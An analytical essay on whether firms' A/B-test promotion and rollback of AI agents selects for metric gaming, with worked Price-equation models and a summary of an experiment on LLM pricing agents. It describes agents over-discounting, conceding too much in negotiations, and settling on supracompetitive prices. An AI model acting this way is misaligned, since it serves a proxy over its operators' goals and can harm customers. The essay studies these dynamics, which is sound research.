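# Whether promotion and rollback decisions shape the behavior of AI agents

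## How firms promote and retire AI agents, and the argument that this selects for metric gaming

AI agents are programs, today mostly built around large language models, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as looking up an order, changing a price, or sending a counteroffer. Firms use them to set prices, bargain with suppliers and customers, and answer support requests. Engineers keep writing new versions of these agents. They try each one on part of the traffic, compare its score with the current version's, and keep whichever scores better.

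On one view, repeated decisions to promote or roll back agents favor those that raise the score without benefiting the firm, even though nobody at the firm wants such agents. On the opposing view, firms test too few versions, get results that are too noisy, and intervene too often for this effect to matter. Both sides can accept that agents sometimes raise a score by bad means, but they disagree about whether promotion and rollback decisions make this more common.

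A *variant* is one version of an agent. Variants may differ in their underlying model, prompt (the agent's standing written instructions), tools or settings. The *incumbent* is the variant now in use, and the *challenger* is the new one. An *A/B test* is a randomized comparison of the two on live customers or transactions. A *promotion* is the decision to give the challenger all or most of the traffic, and a *rollback* is the decision to withdraw a variant already in use and restore an earlier one.

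### One promotion cycle

An online shop might use an agent to decide which customers get a discount, and how large. It could run the agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for agents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A/B tests for agents became generally available there in June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026).

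The cycle starts with a challenger, which an engineer can write by hand or have a language model write. In the second case, as AWS's *Recommendations* explains, the engineer gives the service traces (logs of the agent's past sessions), names an evaluator "as the reward signal", and gets back a rewritten prompt. An evaluator is an automatic scorer, sometimes itself a language model, that grades sessions on qualities such as helpfulness or success at the user's task. Before customers use the challenger, the firm can test it on a fixed set of cases and drop it if it does badly.

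Next the challenger gets a share of the traffic. AWS's *A/B testing* describes a gateway that splits sessions between the two variants in proportions the engineer sets, and keeps each session on one variant. The evaluator scores each session once it ends. The service then reports each variant's mean score, the difference, a confidence interval and a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two variants were equally good. The platform flags the result as significant if the p-value is below 0.05. AWS's *Run an A/B test with configuration bundles* recommends considering deployment if the challenger is significantly better, keeping the incumbent if the challenger is significantly worse, and collecting more sessions otherwise.

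Suppose the challenger wins and the shop promotes it. The evaluator keeps scoring, and AWS advises customers to watch for regressions. Six weeks later, an alarm goes off because profit per order has fallen below a threshold, and an engineer restores the old variant. *Introducing the agent performance loop*, AWS's launch post for the feature, describes each configuration as a fixed, numbered snapshot, so swapping one for another requires no new code. AWS also plans alarms that automatically write and test a new challenger when a score drops, then queue the result for a person to review.

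If no alarm goes off, the next cycle starts from the winning variant. According to AWS's *How it works*, that variant receives all the traffic, and its traces become the basis for the next challenger.

The example AWS uses to teach this resembles the imagined shop. It is a support agent with three tools, one of which applies a discount of whatever percentage the agent picks. The incumbent is prompted to be a helpful assistant. The challenger is also prompted to check order status unasked, offer discounts on delayed orders, and summarize what it did. The test sends 80% of sessions to the incumbent and 20% to the challenger, and scores both only on helpfulness, not on what the discounts cost. A customer who gets a discount on a late order will plausibly look well served, so the challenger could win because of its discounts. It could equally win because of its summaries, and the discounts would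 still go into production, because the shop promotes whole variants rather than single behaviors.

This is a tutorial, not a record of what a firm did. AWS tells users to check every evaluator, since a challenger may improve one score while harming another, but that advice only helps firms that have set up an evaluator for cost. A companion tutorial, AWS's *Run an A/B test with target-based routing*, compares two base models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Its sample output shows 24 sessions for the incumbent and 6 for the challenger, mean scores of 0.72 and 0.85, and a flag marking the difference as significant. The figures are meant to show the format, but a reader who copied the example would be promoting an agent based on six sessions.

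### What counts as gaming

The *metric* is the score the firm uses to decide whether to promote or roll back an agent. The *goal* is what the firm wants the metric to stand for, such as long-run profit. *Metric gaming* is raising the metric in ways that do not serve the goal, or that harm it.

The textbook case in pricing is a discount that pulls next month's sales into the test week. Suppose a shop normally sells 1,000 units a week at $20, each costing $12, for a profit of $8,000. A challenger charges $18 during the test week and sells 1,500 units, so it wins with a profit of $9,000. But if the 500 extra units went to customers who would otherwise have paid full price the month after, the shop gains $1,000 now and forgoes $4,000 later. A platform that scores each session when it ends cannot detect this loss, because the missing purchases would have happened afterwards.

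An even simpler way to game a metric is available to agents that negotiate, which can concede too much. If the metric is the share of talks that end in a deal, an agent that closes 70 out of 100 at an average profit of $600 scores higher than one that closes 50 at $1,000, even though it earns the firm $42,000 instead of $50,000.

The agent doesn't need to know about the metric in either example, let alone aim at it, because the definition concerns effects. The agent's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, are what matter over many cycles. An agent has a disposition to discount if it uses the discount tool whenever a customer sounds annoyed, but not if it gave one absurd discount because of a garbled database entry.

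Three other things can produce a winning score, and it is easy to mistake them for gaming:

| What happened | Score in the test | Score in a repeat test | Firm's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest improvement | Up | Up | Up |
| Metric gaming | Up | Up | Flat or down |
| Lucky win | Up | Back to the old level | Unchanged |
| Supracompetitive pricing | Up | Up | Up, at customers' expense |

A repeat test exposes luck but not gaming, because a gaming variant really does score higher. A *supracompetitive price* is one above the level that independent competition would produce. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, review experiments in which separate pricing agents, playing the same market game over and over, settled on such prices. That may be bad for customers and a matter for competition authorities, but a shop whose goal is profit got what it wanted, so its metric did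 not mislead it. (If the shop counts staying clear of antitrust trouble as part of its goal, the line moves.)

### Selection, and the other ways an agent can end up like this

Suppose that after a year of promotions the shop's agent gives away far more than the first one did. There are at least four possible explanations. One is *selection pressure*, the average push on a disposition that comes from keeping some variants and retiring others because of their scores.

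The model may already have had a habit of pleasing people when the shop got it, since gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by adjusting its internal weights in many small steps, can instill one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of training to the development of a single organism, and compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. The vocabulary is not settled, though, since the paper also calls gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's systems.

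*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "selection" broadly, for any process by which a tendency inside an AI gains influence because of the behavior it causes. One of its slogans is that "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". But the essay treats developers' decisions about what to deploy separately from training, because developers often judge a model on evidence that training did not use, so the two can favor opposite tendencies. A shop that rents its model can easily separate them, since the lab does the training and the shop decides what to promote.

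Alternatively, someone may have chosen the behavior. Hadfield and Koh note that people often prefer to have an agent who is less desperate for a deal bargain for them, and that they can choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. If a firm prompts an agent to be stubborn and it negotiates stubbornly, the firm designed that behavior. AgentCore's automatic prompt-writer falls between design and selection. It writes prompts to improve a score, so a challenger may already be good at gaming that score before any customer uses it.

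The last candidate is *drift*, a change in a disposition caused by chance in which variants the firm keeps. Two challengers may be equally good, and the firm may keep the one that discounts more because it happened to have a luckier week. Philosophers of biology have long argued over how to separate drift from selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports one proposal, that selection is sampling which discriminates between the things sampled. On that account, selection for discounting requires that variants survived partly because they discounted more, not just that those variants survived more often.

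In a thought experiment that isolates the effect of selection, a second firm starts with the same model as the first and writes its challengers by the same method, but promotes them by coin toss. Training and design still shape its agents, which also drift at random. If the first firm's agents game their metrics more than the second's, on average over many such pairs of firms, selection explains the difference.

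Hammond and colleagues briefly apply the idea to deployed agents. They describe being "discarded and replaced" by developers and users, based on performance after deployment, as a selection pressure that could become more relevant in future. They distinguish this from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. For example, two shops with frozen agents can undercut each other for years without either agent changing. They offer no data from firms. The closest evidence they cite is a simulation by Vallinder and Hughes, in which language models played a repeated game of cooperation over several generations and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 populations began near 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. The same selection scheme therefore led to different levels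 of cooperation depending on the model, but the game did not include a firm or a gap between a metric and a goal.

### The argument in five premises

The standard account of what selection requires comes from biology. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals vary, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and said that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes, so the conditions do not rule out selection among prompts that engineers copy and edit.

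Applied to promotion decisions, the argument runs as follows:

1. Variants differ in their disposition to game the metric.
2. Gaming raises the metric.
3. Firms' decisions follow the metric closely enough that variants which game win more often.
4. Later variants inherit the disposition, and the effects of successive promotions add up.
5. Engineers do not undo the result.

If all five premises hold, a firm's agents will game the metric more than they would have under the coin toss. The first premise corresponds to variation in Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, the second and third to differential success, and the fourth to inheritance. The fifth has no counterpart because it concerns engineers, who play no part in natural selection.

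The first premise fails if none of the variants games the metric, because there is then no gaming variant to promote. Similarly, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that many current models probably finish training without learning tricks that training would have rewarded, because they never tried them. Some variant is more likely to game the metric if the prompt-writer aims for a high score.

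The second is an empirical claim, although it looks true by definition. It requires that the agent can take some action that raises the metric without advancing the goal. If the shop had scored its variants on a full year's profit, they would have gained nothing by pulling sales forward.

For the third, AWS's decision rules link metrics to promotion about as directly as rules can, but they are only advice. The launch post stresses that developers choose the evaluator and decide what ships.

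The same post offers some support for the fourth premise. In it, Masashi Shimizu of Nomura Research Institute, a customer, says that each cycle supplies the baseline for the next and that the improvement "compounds". A customer's praise in a vendor's announcement is weak evidence, but a process that accumulates real improvements can also accumulate gaming.

Inheritance can also fail in a subtler way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Samir Okasha. Even when successful parents have a trait and offspring generally resemble their parents, the trait may not spread if the most successful parents are the ones whose offspring resemble them least. The Price equation makes this exact by separating the change due to selection from the change due to imperfect inheritance. Among AI agents, this would happen if the variants that win promotion by gaming metrics were also the ones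 that engineers rewrote most heavily afterwards.

On the fifth, AWS warns that the most dangerous agent failures are silent ones that "look fine on dashboards" and that firms often discover weeks later through customer complaints. AWS sells a tool for finding such failures, so it has reason to exaggerate them. But if the description is right, it fits metric gaming well, and complaints may not expose the problem in the discount case, because few customers complain about a discount that is too large.

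Opponents of this argument reject the third, fourth and fifth premises. They can accept that firms use metrics and still argue that noisy tests and human judgment give a variant that games those metrics little extra chance of promotion. They can also accept that some traits carry over between versions, since a new base model every few months may be enough to make the quirks of old prompts irrelevant. Finally, they argue that when an agent starts giving customers too much, somebody notices and rolls it back.

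The small number of variants also weakens the first premise, though it doesn't refute it. AgentCore runs one A/B test at a time per gateway, and each test compares two variants. A firm that tries only a few challengers a year, each a slight edit of the last, may never produce one that games the metric noticeably more than the others.

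## How far keep-or-retire decisions can shift a disposition

Even if all five premises hold, the effect could be too small to notice. Its size depends on how much variants differ, how strongly gaming correlates with the metric, how noisy the tests are, and how many the firm runs. Biologists and animal breeders worked out most of the arithmetic decades ago, and it requires little beyond school algebra.

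### The Price equation

Suppose the shop splits its traffic evenly between an incumbent that gives a discount in 10% of sessions and a challenger that does so in 14%, for an average of 12%. The challenger wins and takes all the traffic, which raises the average to 14%. An engineer then tidies the winning prompt, and the tidied version gives a discount in 13% of sessions. The promotion raised the average by two percentage points and the rewrite lowered it by one, for a net rise of one point.

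The Price equation does this bookkeeping for any number of variants. Let q be a variant's share of the traffic before the decision and q′ its share afterwards. Let z be its disposition (here the discount rate) and z′ the disposition of the version that engineers derive from it. The average then moves from the sum of q × z to the sum of q′ × z′. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, adds and subtracts the sum of q′ × z, which splits the change in two:

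change in average z = sum of (q′ − q) × z + sum of q′ × (z′ − z)

The sum with (q′ − q) is the *selection term*, the change due to variants gaining or losing traffic (+2 points in the example). The sum with (z′ − z) is the *transmission term*, the change due to new versions differing from the ones they came from (−1 point).

Textbooks usually write the equation with w, the factor by which a variant's share grows, which is 0 for the retired incumbent and 2 for the winner:

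change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

E means an average over the old traffic shares, and Δz is z′ − z. Cov is the covariance, which is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. For the shop, the covariance is (0 × 10 + 2 × 14)/2 − 1 × 12 = 2, as before.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any firm whatever its engineers do, which is why critics have called it a tautology. Frank accepts the label but defends the equation as a way to separate selection from everything else. He agrees that it cannot be used alone to track a population through many rounds. A forecast also requires assumptions about where the next variants come from.

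Those assumptions matter more for software than for animals. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) derives the equation for biological evolution and builds a separate model for AI systems that design their successors. Without mutation, average fitness in the biological model can only rise, which is Fisher's fundamental theorem. But one redesign can change an AI system far more than a mutation changes an animal, and in the model for AI systems, fitness may fall toward zero. Editing one paragraph of a prompt is much closer to Fisher's case than swapping the base model.

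### The breeder's equation, and its twin at Netflix

Firms select agents for high scores on a metric, which indirectly selects for gaming if gaming is correlated with high scores. In the same way, a farmer who breeds only from the heaviest sheep will probably get taller sheep too.

For a single trait, the breeder's equation is R = h² × S. If the chosen parents are 10 kg heavier than the flock (S) and the heritability h² is 0.3, the offspring will be about 3 kg heavier than they would otherwise have been (R). For a second trait that the farmer ignores, the response is

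response = i × h × (genetic correlation between the traits) × (genetic spread of the second trait)

where i is the selection intensity, meaning how far the chosen parents stand above average in standard deviations. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, gets the general version out of the Price equation by multiplying the variances and covariances of all the traits by the slope of fitness on each. If promotions depend on gaming only through the metric, the slope on gaming itself is zero, and all that remains is the covariance between gaming and the metric.

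Statisticians at Netflix arrived at the same expression from the business side. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, asked what a company gains if it launches a new version whenever a quick proxy metric goes up in an A/B test, when what it really wants is something slow such as long-term retention. They assumed that true effects and measurement errors both follow bell curves, with the true effects centered on zero. The average gain per test is then proportional to

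Cov(true effect on the goal, true effect on the proxy) / (spread of measured proxy effects)

The spread in the denominator includes noise, so noisier tests produce smaller gains. The numerator can contain traits other than a goal. If the agent's disposition to game replaces retention, the formula gives the average change in gaming per test and has the same form as the breeder's correlated response. Chou and colleagues' example of a bad proxy is clickbait, which raises engagement but does little for retention. A firm that promotes on engagement should expect more clickbait, at a rate set by the covariance between clickbait and engagement.

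The choice of metric can matter a good deal. A different launch rule, based partly on a new proxy, would have raised cumulative gains in the goal by about 33%, according to an estimate from 123 past Netflix tests. The evidence was moderate (p-values between 0.07 and 0.09), but Netflix adopted the rule.

### One challenger against one incumbent

The formula uses three numbers. The *spread* s is the standard deviation of the difference in disposition between challenger and incumbent. The correlation ρ measures how closely a difference in gaming tracks the true metric effect, which is the difference in the metric that an endless test would find. Even this true effect may still be a misleading measure of the goal. The *reliability* r is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects true differences between variants.

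Suppose the differences in disposition and in score follow bell curves centered on zero, and the firm promotes the challenger whenever its measured score is higher. The average shift then follows in three steps:

1. The challenger wins half the time. When it does, its measured lead averages 0.80 standard deviations, since that is the mean of the upper half of a bell curve (exactly, √(2/π)).
2. Measured scores correlate with true effects at √r, and true effects correlate with gaming at ρ. A measured lead of one standard deviation therefore goes with a rise in gaming of ρ × √r × s on average, so a winning challenger games more than the incumbent by about 0.8 × ρ × √r × s.
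3. When the challenger loses, nothing changes. Averaged over wins and losses, the shift per test is about **0.4 × ρ × √r × s**.

This is the breeder's formula with i = 0.4 and √r in place of h. If gaming variants tend to score worse, ρ is negative, and the same formula implies that keep-or-retire decisions reduce gaming.

Chance also moves the disposition. Half the time, a firm that promotes by coin toss adopts a difference whose average square is s², and half the time it changes nothing, so the average squared change per test is s²/2. The standard deviation of the change is the square root of that, about 0.7 × s. Independent random steps partly cancel, so after n tests this drift has a standard deviation of about 0.7 × s × √n, while selection has added 0.4 × ρ × √r × s × n.

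Selection grows with n and drift only with √n, so selection eventually overtakes. With the exact constants, the two are equal when n × ρ × √r / √(2π) = √(n/2), which gives

n = π / (ρ² × r)

The spread s cancels out. If gaming is weakly correlated with the metric and tests are noisy (say, ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.25), selection needs about 140 tests to catch up. With ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.81, it needs about 6.

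The table shows the expected rise in the share of sessions with a discount, assuming s is 2 percentage points and the shop runs 12 tests a year.

| | ρ = 0.3, r = 0.25 | ρ = 0.8, r = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift per test | 0.12 points | 0.57 points |
| Average shift after 12 tests | 1.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Drift after 12 tests (standard deviation) | 4.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Tests until selection matches drift | about 140 | about 6 |

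After a year, the shop in the left-hand column has roughly a 61% chance of discounting more than it did at the start, which is only a little better than even. The shop in the right-hand column has a chance above 90%.

Selection acts from the first test, even where it takes 140 tests to detect it in one firm's history. Across many firms, drift averages out because its direction varies, while selection pushes the same way wherever gaming is rewarded. In a hundred shops like the one on the left, the average discount rate would be up 1.4 points after a year, with a standard error of about 0.5. The trend could therefore be detected across the industry even though no single shop could distinguish it from luck.

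The numbers for ρ and r are illustrations. For comparison, the simulations that Chou and colleagues built to resemble weak online experiments imply a reliability of one third, and their good proxy correlates with the goal at 0.8. At those values the threshold is about 15 tests. (Reliabilities measured in real A/B tests come later.)

### What the model assumes

The result is a worked model and depends on several simplifications:

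- Challengers are as likely to be better as worse, on both gaming and the metric, and their differences follow bell curves.
- The firm promotes on any measured lead, however small.
- The spread, correlation and reliability stay the same from test to test.
- A winner passes on its whole disposition, and later changes add to it.
- Noise in the scores is independent across tests and unrelated to gaming.
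- Nobody overrules the metric, restores an old version, or deliberately edits the disposition.

Chou and colleagues similarly assume that tests are independent, so that a launch decision in one does not alter the effects in another. They consider this reasonable at Netflix, where many modest changes touch different parts of the product. The assumption is less safe for a single agent, because every test edits the same prompt. An agent that already discounts in 60% of sessions has less room to discount more, and the extra discounts may win fewer sales.

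The fourth assumption is that the transmission term is zero on average. If each rewrite instead removes a fixed fraction of the accumulated gaming, the disposition stops rising once the losses match the gains. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) treats such a balance as common in nature.

Many firms also require statistical significance, as AWS advises. Chou and colleagues note that this only multiplies the average gain by a constant, but the constant can be small. With r = 0.25, requiring p < 0.05 cuts the push on gaming to about a quarter of its strength and raises the threshold from 140 tests to about 220. With r = 0.81, the push keeps about 70% of its strength, and the threshold falls slightly, to 5 tests, because a firm that promotes less often also drifts less.

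### When most challengers are worse

The first assumption is the most doubtful, because a random change to something that already works usually does harm. Computer scientists have studied this case in evolutionary algorithms, programs that search for good solutions by making variations and keeping the better ones. The simplest kind, called (1+1), has one parent and one offspring per round, much like an incumbent and a challenger.

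*Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) models offspring that are on average δ standard deviations worse than their parent. Without noise, the score then grows per round by φ(δ) − δ × Φ⁺(δ), where φ(δ) is the height of the bell curve at δ and Φ⁺(δ) is the area under the curve beyond δ. This growth is 0.399 at δ = 0, rounded to 0.4 above, and 0.083 at δ = 1, a drop of about four fifths.

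Gaming slows down much less. If challengers are on average one standard deviation worse on the metric but no less inclined to game, the push on gaming is φ(1) × ρ × s, or 0.24 × ρ × s, still 60% of the original. Most challengers lose, but those that win have to overcome this handicap, and gaming can help them do so.

Noise makes this worse. If δ is again 1 and reliability is 0.25, a firm that promotes every apparent winner promotes 31% of its challengers, many of them by luck. The true metric *falls* by 0.13 standard deviations per test on average, while gaming still rises by about 0.35 × ρ × √r × s. Requiring significance turns the loss into a gain of 0.004 per test, which suggests that the requirement does more to protect the firm from bad luck than to help it improve.

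*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) studies a noisy (1+1) algorithm on a toy problem where the score of a string of n bits is the number of ones before the first zero. If the algorithm measures the parent again at every comparison, it can finish in reasonable time only when errors are very rare, at a rate on the order of (log n)/n². If it reuses the parent's original score, it can tolerate an error rate that stays constant as the string gets longer.

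An A/B test measures the incumbent afresh every time, so it resembles the fragile version. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) describes how that version can lose ground when the parent looks worse than it is or a poor offspring looks better than it is. Over hundreds of comparisons, a parent will eventually meet one of these errors. Firms can't just keep the old score, because demand changes from month to month, and they run both variants at once to correct for that. The toy problem is also harsher than most prompts, since almost every change near the optimum is useless or harmful. Its exact error rates don't carry over to firms, but the direction of the effect agrees with the calculation above.

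### What more variants buy

A firm can also compare several variants at once and keep the best. If scores follow a bell curve, the best variant scores above the mean by an average of 0.56 standard deviations when there are 2 variants, 1.54 when there are 10, and 2.51 when there are 100. The figure for 2 matches the 0.4 of the pairwise model because the difference between two independent variants has √2 times the spread of a single variant, and 0.4 × √2 = 0.56. The shift in gaming is the figure for the number of variants compared, multiplied by ρ × √r and by the spread of gaming among the variants.

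| Variants compared | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Most information in the choice (bits) | Best-of-n divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.32 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.64 | 5.22 |

Testing fifty times as many variants side by side shifts a disposition only about four and a half times as far. Testing in sequence can shift it much further. If a firm tries 99 edits of one prompt side by side and keeps the best, the prompt's score moves by about 2.5 times the spread of the edits. If it tries them one after another, each time editing the latest winner, the score moves by 99 × 0.4, or about 40 times the spread, provided that the gains add up and the tests are free of noise.

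### How much information a promotion carries

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among n variants carries at most log₂ n bits. The shop runs 12 two-way tests a year, so its promotion decisions add at most 12 bits of information to its agent each year.

The last column of the table measures how far the kept variants, as a group, diverge from the variants the firm started with. Researchers use this divergence for language models that write n answers and return the highest-scoring one. It equals ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. This is less than log₂ n bits because the choice also carries information about the variants that lost.

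*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, which can be far above the true value. If a model has only two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds one bit, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the formula is exact for continuous scores under certain conditions.

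Mroueh also proves that when scores have tails no fatter than a bell curve's, the average gain is at most √(2 × divergence in nats) standard deviations. For the best of 100, the limit is 2.69 and the actual gain is 2.51. Because of the square root, each additional bit raises the limit by less than the one before. One bit can move a trait by up to 1.18 standard deviations, and four bits by at most twice that.

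The same relation lets us express the drift threshold as an amount of information. A lemma in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) shows that moving the mean of a standard bell curve by m takes at least m²/2 nats. In the pairwise model, learning who won moves the expected difference in gaming by 0.8 × ρ × √r standard deviations, up or down, which takes at least ρ² × r/π nats. Multiplying this by the threshold of π/(ρ² × r) tests gives one nat, so selection catches up with drift at about the point where the firm's decisions have carried about 1.4 bits of information about gaming. With ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.25, each test supplies only about a hundredth of a bit.

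### Why a few bits can still change behavior

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task, takes in far more information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts about one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits for a modest training run on math problems and 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model. The shop's 12 bits a year look negligible by comparison, and an A/B test is an inefficient way to get them because it reduces thousands of customer sessions to a single answer.

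However, the amount of information needed depends on how far the new behavior is from what the model already does. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, or 208 bits, in a model with seven billion parameters. The model's accuracy on a set of math word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Finding this change took 90,000 scored attempts, from three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each. The experiment shows that a small change can have large effects, but it leaves open whether a dozen tests a year could find one.

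*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, suggests that reinforcement learning can work with little information because every bit of reward concerns the task, whereas ordinary training on text supplies far more bits, most of them irrelevant to any given task. On this account, a few bits of reward are enough to bring out a skill that the model already has in some form, but not to teach it a language from scratch.

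Promotions should have the same strengths and limits. A language model can already flatter, concede and offer discounts, so a prompt that makes it do so more often is easy to find. If one challenger in a hundred has such a habit, making it universal takes 6.6 bits. An elaborate scheme that would turn up in one prompt in a quadrillion takes about 50 bits. The shop's promotions could not supply that many in four years, even if there were no noise and every bit went toward the scheme. An automatic prompt-writer could shorten that search, because it draws on scores from many past sessions before the A/B test begins.

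## How many variants firms test and how much they differ

The first premise, that variants differ in how inclined they are to game the metric, is weak if firms test only a few nearly identical variants. The example above uses 12 tests a year and a spread of 2 percentage points, but real firms may differ greatly on both.

### How many tests one agent goes through

*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft runs 100,000 A/B tests a year. That total covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how many challengers any one part of a product faces. Airbnb ran 250 experiments on its search results in a year and a half, which is a closer comparison.

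The best-documented agent is Fin, a customer-support agent from the company formerly called Intercom. Fin's *why not just ship it* reports thousands of experiments over three years, or about 19 a week if "thousands" means 3,000. Pedro Tabacof, a machine learning scientist at the company, told the podcast The Experimentation Edge that one to two dozen experiments are usually running at once and that hundreds of challengers have gone into production. The company may run a separate test for a change as small as a corrected comma in a prompt.

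Few firms have enough traffic to run many tests. Fin serves around 10,000 businesses and can collect millions of samples in a few days. HappyRobot, which sells voice agents, is probably more typical. *How A/B tests compound agent intelligence* (Cordova, 2026), by a HappyRobot engineer, describes a test for a telecom company whose agent phones customers and offers them a different plan. The test compared three voices over three weeks. Customers accepted the offer in 13.0% of calls with the old voice, and in 15.7% and 12.1% with the two new ones. A firm running such tests one after another could complete about 17 a year. Cordova warns that once the easy gains are gone, a single test may take months.

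No comparable count was found for an agent that sets prices or negotiates, though some firm may have published one. The available figures suggest that firms run anywhere from a handful of tests a year to about a thousand. In the weak case worked out earlier, selection needs about 140 tests to catch up with drift. That takes less than two months at 19 tests a week, but almost 12 years for the shop that runs 12 tests a year.

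A business that rents Fin can be using a version that came out of thousands of A/B tests, even if the business has never run one itself. The vendor decided most of those tests by its own metric. For pricing agents bought from a vendor, the number of variants the vendor tests may therefore matter more than the number the customer tests.

### Why the count says little by itself

In the pairwise model, the shift per test is proportional to the spread s, the typical difference in disposition between challenger and incumbent. All else equal, one test with a spread of 20 points produces the same total shift as a hundred tests with a spread of 0.2 points.

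Smaller differences between variants also make a test less reliable if the noise stays the same. If a test has a reliability of 0.81 and the differences in both disposition and metric shrink to a tenth, its reliability drops to about 0.04. It would take about 45 of these tests to shift disposition as far as the original test did, rather than the 10 it would take if reliability had not changed.

Most changes that firms test on websites have little effect on the metric. Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of experiments, say that the typical effect is below 1% and that effects rarely exceed 2 or 3%. Airbnb's 250 experiments added up to a 6% improvement. In a review of 1,001 experiments by another testing platform, the median effect was 0.1% but the average was 2.1%, so a minority of large effects must have pulled the average up.

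These figures describe only the metric, and two variants with similar scores can behave quite differently. Firms can also change an agent more than they can change most web pages, because they can replace the whole underlying model. According to OpenAI, Intercom did this in live tests that compared GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 on resolution rates and customer satisfaction.

### Four models in the same market

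In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured how much models can differ when given the same job and prompt. Four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to make, and a language model sets each seller's price. Each period, the model gets a table of the last 20 periods and the short plan and lesson it wrote for itself in the previous period. The goal in the prompt is the highest cumulative profit over the long run, with no mention of undercutting or cooperation. The sellers cannot communicate.

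Sellers in this market would charge 1.33 if they competed independently and 2.05 if they formed a cartel to maximize joint profit. Lee's main measure is the share of the *monopoly rent* (cartel profit minus competitive profit) that the sellers capture.

The models were the cheapest ones from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Lee tried 11 market compositions: four with a single model, six with two sellers each from two models, and one with all four models. Each composition ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the results cover the last 50. In the single-model markets they were:

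| Model running all four sellers | Share of monopoly rent | Average price | Runs that reached a stable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

In 14 of GPT's 20 runs, its sellers' prices drifted so far above the cartel price that customers stopped buying, and in two runs they fell below cost. GPT's negative share is therefore not evidence that its sellers competed.

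Each model ran 220 sellers over the whole experiment, and every Gemini seller opened at a price of 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. The first premise depends on stable differences of this kind. Claude's and Gemini's profits were statistically indistinguishable even though Gemini's average price was 20% higher, so profit may reveal little about how the models behave. A firm choosing between them on profit would be choosing almost at random, but customers would notice the difference in price.

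One shop cannot replace every seller in its market, so the mixed markets are more realistic. Swapping two of four DeepSeek sellers for Gemini raised the average price from 1.51 to 1.82 and the share of rent the sellers captured from 24% to 73%. Gemini and Claude together captured 92%, more than either did alone, while Claude and DeepSeek captured only 33%. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT reached a stable price, compared with 102 of 120 without it. With all four models present, the sellers captured 2% of the rent.

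On average, mixing models made no significant difference (31% of the rent in mixed markets, 40% in single-model ones). After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the seven mixed markets differs significantly from its single-model counterparts on Lee's main test, although the four-model market does on a secondary test. The effects of particular mixtures are therefore less certain than the differences between models.

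In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini's high opening price raised prices in its markets, but its rivals got most of the benefit. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and captured 59% of the rent per seller, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and captured 87%. Economists call this price leadership, where the seller that holds the price up loses customers to those just below it. The gap lasted because, after the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only 22% of the time. Lee writes that the same ranking holds with all four models present, but in the figures for that market, Claude (16%) is slightly ahead of DeepSeek (12%), followed by Gemini (9%) and GPT (−29%).

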